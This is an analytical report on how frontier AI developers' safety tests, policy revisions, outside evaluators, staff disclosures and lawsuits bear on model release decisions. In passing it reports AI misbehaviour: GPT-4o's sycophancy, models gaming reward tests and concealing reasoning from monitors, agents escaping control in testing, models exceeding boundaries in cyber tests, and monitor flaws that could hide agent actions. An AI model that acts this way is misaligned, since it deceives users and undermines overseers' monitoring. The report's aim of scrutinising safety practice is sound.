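The delays were an expensive way to make a political point, and Amodei called them costly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier. New shareholders would not normally want the company to have fewer products to sell. But a reputation for caution also has commercial value. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

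### Results and other reasons for restraint

The best public evidence that a result caused a restriction comes from comparing models. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections than Sonnet 4, and OpenAI imposed stricter controls on Astra, at the Critical level, than it had on models at the High level. In Astra's case, the rule also came before the finding, and the restriction applied to the abilities that had caused concern.

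Developers may delay a release as a precaution even when no test result prompts it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because the technology was new and the company was unsure how safe it was and did not want to start a race. He did not cite a score as the cause. Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 were also a precaution, but the company adopted them in response to tests that had left it uncertain. A clearly low result would have allowed it to release the model under the old rules, as it did with Sonnet 4.

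Commercial reasons are harder to separate from safety reasons because both often support the same decision. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both dangerous and a poor product. OpenAI could have held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it feared serious harm, because it expected customer complaints, or both. Even the internal test scores might not settle this, since bad scores would worry the safety team and the sales team equally. A record of the discussion would be more useful, particularly if it showed whether anyone had proposed releasing the model to customers willing to accept its faults.

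Government pressure is sometimes easier to trace, because orders and court filings create records outside the company. OpenAI faced some in September 2026. It announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, and Engadget reported that Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. But neither event shows that an official asked OpenAI to withhold this model. Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, so OpenAI would not have needed to withhold anything to please him.

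A company can also act for several reasons at once, as OpenAI did in August. After the Hugging Face attack, it would probably have strengthened its research systems regardless of Astra's scores. But it would have had much less reason to reserve Astra's strongest cyber functions for a few testers if the tests had shown they were no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

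## Results that were outweighed, came late or met a changed rule

A worrying result doesn't always change a release. Executives may give other evidence more weight, the tests or the report on them may come too late, or the developer may rewrite the rule that set the consequences for such a result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and rash plans. In a post of 2 May, OpenAI described the evidence it had before the release:

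| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, which staff run on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI decided that a few testers' impressions were not enough to hold back an update that scored well and pleased its users, and later said this decision was wrong. None of its capability thresholds covered flattery, so no published threshold determined how it should respond to the testers' unease.

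The good results were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' approval therefore helped both to shape the model and to justify its release. Because people often like flattery, the A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Of the evidence listed, only the experts' impressions came close to revealing it.

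By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes to its process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the numbers look good.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing count for more in the decision.
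- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some users can volunteer to try a version before its launch.

The first promise matters most because it lets a tester's judgement outweigh a favourable score. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is consistent with that promise, because that model's fault was also in its behaviour.

OpenAI's post is one of the clearest public accounts of a release decision, because it gives the conflicting evidence, the choice and the reason for it. But OpenAI wrote it after the update had failed in public, and would probably never have published it if users hadn't complained. The post also doesn't identify who made the decision or give the number of testers who had doubts.

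### A week of tests for the first GPT-4o

A year earlier, the concern had been too little time for testing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. One person told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

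OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said they had completed the tests on a tight schedule, and that the company was rethinking its approach. Both accounts can be true, because staff can finish every test on the list and still have too little time to try better prompts, investigate an odd result or argue about what it means.

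The system card appeared on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. OpenAI graded the model "medium" overall because of its persuasiveness, which allowed release under the company's 2023 framework. There is no public sign that longer testing would have changed the grade. But because the launch date was already fixed, a doubt that needed another two weeks of work was much less likely to stop the release than a clear failure.

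### Cards that came late or never came

In 2025 several developers released prominent models without a card:

| Model | Release | First system or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

Google said that the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety, but the release was open to the public. The first model card contained little about dangerous capabilities, and Google published a fuller version on 28 April, 34 days after the release. In August about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for a model's card, which gave Google some basis for its reply. Still,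 a report loses much of its purpose when the public has already been using the model for a month.

OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model and so would not get its own system card. That may have been a fair judgement, as OpenAI already had stronger models. But readers had to trust the company's view of the model's ability without the tests that would have supported it.

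xAI gave outsiders the least to go on. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but for six weeks nobody outside could see what it had found.

A model card published after release is weaker evidence about the release decision, because the developer can write it after seeing how the release went and can choose which results to emphasise. A developer that publishes the card with the model has at least committed to its claims before anybody knows the outcome. Even when the card is late, the tests may have been on time, and Google and xAI may both have had good results on release day.

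Reporting improved later in 2025. In November, xAI released Grok 4.1 with a model card, and Google published one for Gemini 3 Pro along with a report under its safety framework. Today, a developer covered by California's SB 53 could face a penalty for a delay like Grok 4's and could no longer decide for itself what counts as a frontier model.

### Anthropic's admitted shortfalls of October 2024

Anthropic's clearest admissions concern its own tests. On 15 October 2024, after a year under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the policy. It published version 2.0 of the policy the same day.

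| Requirement | What happened | What Anthropic then did |
|---|---|---|
| Test at least every three months | The latest round finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Test autonomy with tasks given in the policy | Staff used other tasks without first revising the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether a revision was necessary |
| Bring out the model's full ability | Some tests lacked step-by-step reasoning or the best of several attempts | Began tracking such gaps |
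| Show a sixfold safety buffer | The tests in one domain were not designed to show it | Replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates |

The buffer was a margin in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic was supposed to test again whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. After that growth, a model that had passed with a sixfold buffer would still need 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Without evidence for the buffer, a model could pass one test and reach the threshold before the next.

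Anthropic judged the risk from all four shortfalls to be minimal. It said the three extra days had led to better tests and nobody could yet predict the buffer with confidence. It expected abilities to grow smoothly enough that rough predictions would do for now. These explanations are plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing faults that outsiders could hardly have found.

In three of the four cases, though, Anthropic changed the rule. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Dropping the sixfold figure was defensible, because a requirement that nobody can meet is a poor safeguard. But Anthropic had missed the requirement before deciding it was unrealistic, and no outsider had to agree.

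Version 2.0 made a larger change to how tests count. Anthropic stopped using evaluations that it specified in advance and its board approved, and instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests can miss new dangers, can be stricter than the threshold itself, and go out of date faster than a board can approve replacements. The drawback is that readers can no longer compare a score with a level the board approved before anyone knew the result.

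### How a revised rule can change a finding

The invented network model had an upper bound of 55% against an indicator level of 50%, so its developer could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. Suppose the developer had raised the level to 60% a week before publishing the finding. The same result would then have ruled the threshold out, although nobody had learned anything new about the model. The developer might have had a good reason, such as a mistake in the professionals' average it had used to set the level. To judge the change, a reader needs the old level, the date of the revision and the date the developer first saw the score.

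Anthropic makes this easier than most companies, because it keeps old versions online and marks the changes in many of the new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of every revision since 2023. Four revisions came close to an important finding or release:

| Version and date | Earlier rule | New rule | What came next or just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Model security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider | Claude Opus 4 released 8 days later |
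| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Pause training if the required security is missing | Promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic had called an automated-research threshold hard to rule out 14 days earlier |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Novel weapons: the model significantly helps expert-backed teams | The model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Claude Mythos 5 found below the threshold 14 days later |
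| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Automated research: AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Twice the pace expected without AI and twice the fastest earlier pace, or models that can replace all research staff | Cut-off date of the August Risk Report 7 days later |

### Version 2.2 and the security of Claude Opus 4

The level 3 protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 include a standard for guarding the model's files against theft. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, defined in a footnote as people who have standing access to systems that process those files or can request temporary access. It still covered employees without that access, criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies.

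Anthropic said that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model. A trick that defeats the filters is more likely to lead to that kind of widespread use than a theft is, and few employees could steal the files. For automated research, the main danger was sabotage by the model, which doesn't require a theft.

The weakness in this reasoning is that one thief could publish the files, letting anybody run the model without its filters. In that case, the number of employees able to steal it would matter much less than the chance that one of them did. Anthropic could still be right that theft is the less likely route, but it gave no estimate for either route, and it isn't clear from the footnote how many people could request access.

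Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected at the time that Anthropic had lowered the bar at the last minute in order to meet it. The revision made no difference to the release if Anthropic already met the earlier standard, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. If not, the old text would have required equivalent interim measures or, if those failed, stronger restrictions.

### The end of the unconditional pause

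In version 2.2, Anthropic still firmly promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed the level 3 security standard, the company would pause training until the standard was in place. It also promised to withdraw a model from use or delete its files in extreme cases, which it expected to be rare.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic described a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

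Another footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Its statement that the previous policy had bound it "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" is therefore not quite accurate. Version 3.0 made this emergency exception the ordinary basis of the policy.

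Some promises to delay remain. One applies when Anthropic is clearly in the lead. Another applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match their overall protection, and delay until it does. A single such competitor that couldn't make a strong case would release Anthropic from this second promise. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

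Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a public exchange about whether Anthropic has kept to its principles. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, cited version 3 as evidence that it has not, because Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei answered by listing costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos and strict filtering in biology. Zvi agrees that they were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

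These decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, and its delays of November 2026 are further evidence. In April it also clarified that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate. But under the new policy outsiders can mostly only ask Anthropic to pause, whereas they could have used the old promise to argue that it had to.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of former goals, so readers can check a claim of success against the goal as first written, which most companies' safety goals don't allow. One goal, set in February with a target date of January 2027, was to find ways around the filters on chemical and biological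 weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults). Anthropic reports that it met this goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

### A new definition of novel weapons

Anthropic said it revised the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". The change made the threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another.

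Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the new wording, which is much more demanding, the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. Anthropic compares this with what such a team could have done using the best AI models of 2023.

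The required amount of harm, however, fell. The February threshold concerned weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that could do comparable damage. A model that could replace the specialists needed for a weapon of that size would have crossed the new threshold but not necessarily the old one.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but found that it had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's description of the model is close to the first half of the February wording, so the change may have decided the finding. The change may also have made no difference, because significant help with a smaller weapon would not have met the February standard for damage.

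The change probably affected the published finding more than the safeguards. Anthropic already restricted risky biology in its generally available models. Crossing the threshold would have committed it to extending its existing biological protections to more kinds of use, and to sharing concerning threat pathways and policy advice with policymakers. But the published finding influences how seriously governments and other developers take a model, and they would interpret "crossed" very differently from "not crossed".

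### What the dates can prove

Dates establish the order of events and sometimes make coincidence unlikely. Anthropic issued three versions of its policy in the 497 days from 15 October 2024 to 24 February 2026. If a model's release had fallen on a random day in that period, the chance of its coming within eight days after a revision would have been:

(3 × 8) / 497 ≈ 5%

Claude Opus 4 came so soon after version 2.2 that the release and the revision were probably connected, but the connection could be innocent. Opus 4 was the first model to need the level 3 standard, and people read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it. Staff preparing for the release might have noticed that the old text demanded protection they considered unnecessary, or that they couldn't provide the protection it demanded, and the dates fit both explanations.

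In 2026, revisions were so frequent that a 14-day gap is much weaker evidence. Anthropic had four successive versions in force between 24 February and 8 July. A random date in those 134 days had about a 42% chance (4 × 14 / 134) of falling within 14 days after one of them took effect. The novel-weapons wording was new in only two of the four, which lowers the chance to about 21%, still too high to rule out coincidence.

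Better evidence would be a dated draft showing whether staff proposed the new wording before or after they saw the results. Anthropic had probably begun testing Mythos 5 by 26 May, since such tests take weeks, but that doesn't show what the people who revised the policy knew. A developer could remove most of the suspicion without releasing internal documents by publishing the finding under both the old and new wording. If the model stays below the threshold under both, the timing of the change no longer matters.

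### The moving threshold for automated research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research more often than any other threshold. Until February 2026 it had two, AI R&D-4 for replacing an entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic removed the lower one in version 3.0 of its policy, two weeks after saying it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached it. The remaining threshold was closer to AI R&D-5.

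Anthropic had described the higher threshold with a calculation. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after initial training added a factor of 3:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of such progress in one year would be a factor of 35², or roughly 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Version 3.0 dropped these figures but kept the basic idea, setting the threshold at AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year.

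Removing the AI R&D-4 threshold reduced protection less than it seems to, because Anthropic was already doing what the threshold required. But the company lost an early signal, because a research lab could have AI doing the work of many junior staff well before its overall progress doubled.

In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. On its policy page it said this did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" while calling the revision mostly a clarification.

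Version 3.4 addressed a case in which AI doubles the rate of progress without any visible acceleration. This could happen if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI's help, and AI kept it at the old pace. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might simply continue without speeding up. The comparison with the fastest earlier pace, which must cover at least three generations of models, rules it out. If past progress averaged 1 unit a year and the fastest sustained progress was 1.3, the required pace rises from 2 units a year to 2.6.

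The new text makes the threshold easier to reach in another way, because models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet it regardless of the pace of progress. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has "proven difficult to operationalize".

This revision came a week before the August Risk Report's cut-off date, and the wording could easily have decided the finding in this case. If the baseline behind METR's speed-up figure of 1.97 had been 1.5% lower, the figure would have reached the required factor of two.

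Evidence for such a threshold also tends to come late. Zinner explains that by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them has already happened. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in November by basing its finding on the acceleration it expected. So the July revision did not prevent the finding, although it may have delayed it.

The rule may soon change again. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic is considering updating its policy to preserve human control over the development of its models. The company does not expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. The update would presumably add a restriction.

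Other revisions have also strengthened the written policy, but Zvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its new power to request an outside review of the August report.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals and its next framework

OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, a day before it released o3. This version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would change the level of danger in the world whatever OpenAI did.

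The clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in one way, because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic set no such minimum, but it promised to campaign for regulation. Critics can reasonably object that both clauses make a company's safeguards depend on what its least careful competitor does.

Other changes in the same version attracted less notice. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle it through other policies. GPT-4o's "medium" grade had come from its persuasion result, so a similar result would no longer count under the framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also cut back its promise to test specially trained versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes.

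OpenAI began another rewrite of its safety rules in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the plan on 18 August, 11 days after OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. To its credit, OpenAI applied the existing threshold rather than waiting for new ones, and found on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

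An essay of 30 November suggests what rules OpenAI might want later. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposes that all leading developers show sufficient safeguards before passing successive thresholds, so that careful companies aren't put at a disadvantage. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

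A general measure of this kind would be harder to adjust to fit one inconvenient result than a threshold worded in terms of a particular weapon or job. It would also be less directly tied to any specific harm, because a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show whether it can help someone make a virus.

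## Evidence from testers, staff, regulators, courts and financial filings

Developers wrote most of the public evidence about their own release decisions, but other people hold evidence too. Outside testers know what they told a developer before a launch, and employees may know how executives reacted. State attorneys general and courts can demand files that a company would not choose to publish. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks to investors, who can sue if the description misleads them.

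### Outside testing before release

Outside testing before release was rare at first. An early count in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found only one recent case, in which Google DeepMind shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK's AI institute. The testers got the models with safety training in place and couldn't train them further. Consistent with this, METR's list of its own evaluations begins with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and has no further entry until GPT-4o, almost 17 months later.

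The US government's AI Safety Institute then signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the first of their kind. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such agreements as voluntary, so government testers see a model before release only if the developer lets them. METR depends on developers in the same way, and it worked with the developer on 12 of the 15 evaluations on its list. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose model files anyone can download.

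How much testers can find out depends on their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, from January 2026, distinguishes three depths:

- With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, or train it on their own data.
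- With white-box access, they can see and change its internal workings in full.

The paper defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each pairing a depth of access to the model with a matching amount of information about it. It suggests that AL3, the deepest, may suit cases where the deployment decision depends on the test results. Many outside testers get only black-box access.

The statement "an outside lab tested the model" would be true of the invented network model whatever access the lab had, but the results could differ widely. If the lab had to leave the filter on, it might see the model solve only 5 of the 40 tasks and not know whether the filter or the model's own limits caused the failures. With the filter off, the lab might confirm the developer's result of 12. If the lab could also train the model on records of past break-ins, the model might solve 22, which is above the 50% indicator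 level.

Testers also need time, and the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the January paper, testers who have three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. But if testers start earlier, the developer may change the model before releasing it. For o3, OpenAI gave testers both early snapshots and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

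Outsiders can't easily tell whether test results arrived in time to affect a release decision. METR's reports on o3 and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on the day of release, so METR must have tested both models beforehand. But OpenAI and Anthropic could have fixed their launch dates before seeing any results. METR's report on GPT-4o appeared 86 days after launch. A tester could remove most of the doubt by publishing the date it gave the developer its results.

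Even a timely result from an independent evaluation may have little influence on the release decision. OpenAI writes that independent evaluations supplement those it runs under its Preparedness Framework, and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as additional evidence. A developer can take such evidence seriously and still release the model over a tester's objection.

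Outside testers and developers' own staff sometimes test model versions with lowered safeguards that customers never use. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two partners testing its models' cyber abilities had found incidents in which the models acted beyond the intended boundaries. Such findings are useful evidence of what the models can do, but weak evidence of whether the released product's filters work.

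### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could in principle watch executives make a decision. METR and Redwood Research tried a version of this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. The two researchers found several flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

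OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended.

In September, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him. The arrangements since then have differed widely:

| Arrangement | People and time | What they can see | What they can publish |
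|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, the summer pilot | One person each, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without independently disclosing OpenAI's redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |
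| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, tests of their alignment and safety case documents | Nothing about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Its own assessments, minus a few narrow categories of information |

OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes them but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. None of the initial assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

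These first assessments may therefore reveal very little about release decisions, even if they reveal a good deal about the models. An eight-week assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to start in early 2027 could be more useful, because Transluce would receive information on how test results inform release decisions.

Apollo's terms also limit what it can repeat. If an engineer tells Apollo that executives dismissed a failed test, Apollo may not publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know what the engineer had said.

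METR has more freedom at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's publications. Anthropic may request the removal only of certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may then explain what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. The terms of METR's autumn study were stricter.

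Anthropic groups its outside evaluators into three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without Anthropic's approval, but SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs permission to publish. When a tester reports finding nothing alarming, readers need to know its tier, because a tester that needs permission might have found something it couldn't publish.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers complicate their independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business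 with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. METR takes no payment but still depends on developers for access and computing.

### What employees have disclosed

Complaints made through a company's internal channels rarely become public, so outsiders mostly learn of employees' concerns through the press. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions.

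Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries from the story, that reinforcement learning can teach models to game the tests that reward them, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. System cards don't usually disclose such debates, because developers write them for models they have already decided to release.

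OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said the company might hold back even at a cost. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. In their replies, the companies did not dispute that the debate took place, but they did not confirm what the sources said about the models.

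The story has so many sources that it is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance, but it is thin evidence about any particular decision. In the published summaries, the sources are anonymous and no test score or memo supports their account. Readers can't tell which sources ran the tests and which only heard about them. The views of a couple of dozen people also don't show what most staff think, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September.

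Six days after the story, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Employees' worries may have contributed, but the company could hardly have planned both the pause and a six-week delay in training in less than a week. The sources were probably describing a discussion that was already well under way.

Employees who speak to outsiders may risk their jobs. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. According to Zvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

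Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements to their access, although Altman had already promised access like an employee's. He says no colleague he asked could give a good reason for the negotiations, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, embedded evaluators will learn less from employees who don't know what they may share.

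### Investigations by authorities

Authorities can demand documents that testers are barred by contract from sharing or that employees are afraid to disclose. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. But it normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public may not see the evidence unless the agency brings a case.

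Lawmakers work more openly, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas and publish what they receive. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). An Australian parliamentary hearing followed in October, although Australian lawmakers have little practical power over files in California. The attack took place during an internal evaluation, so an inquiry into it would mainly produce records about testing and security. It would cover release decisions only if somebody asked how the attack had affected them.

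California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already made some evidence public. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is still useful because a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failures to an attorney general.

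The next step in studying release decisions would be to match the dates of those incidents with OpenAI's releases. If an agent escaped control a week before a launch, that should have come up in the discussion of whether to go ahead, but the total alone doesn't show whether it did.

### Lawsuits as a source of records

In its complaint, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, so they remain allegations.

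Florida's attorney general alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings. If documents supported this, they would show that decision-makers received evidence and disregarded it. But in the complaint, the attorney general claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. The state makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", which means that it thinks the allegation is true but doesn't claim to know it first-hand.

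Lawsuits produce better evidence if the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. To prove that OpenAI knew its testing was unsafe, California would need records of what staff found, whom they told and what those people did. A warning to the Safety Advisory Group, or an executive's reply to one, could become an exhibit. But the parties may settle first, and a judge may seal exhibits that contain trade secrets.

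California's suit is unlikely to frighten OpenAI through fines. The state asks for $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. If a court counted every one of 80 incidents as a single violation, each defendant would pay:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

The state also wants court orders and any profits that OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more.

### Anthropic's prospectus

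On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares. Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the earlier prospectus from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

Several of Anthropic's warnings concern its release decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company writes that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning in the filing that it may discover some capabilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway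 AI* quotes another warning, that AI progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

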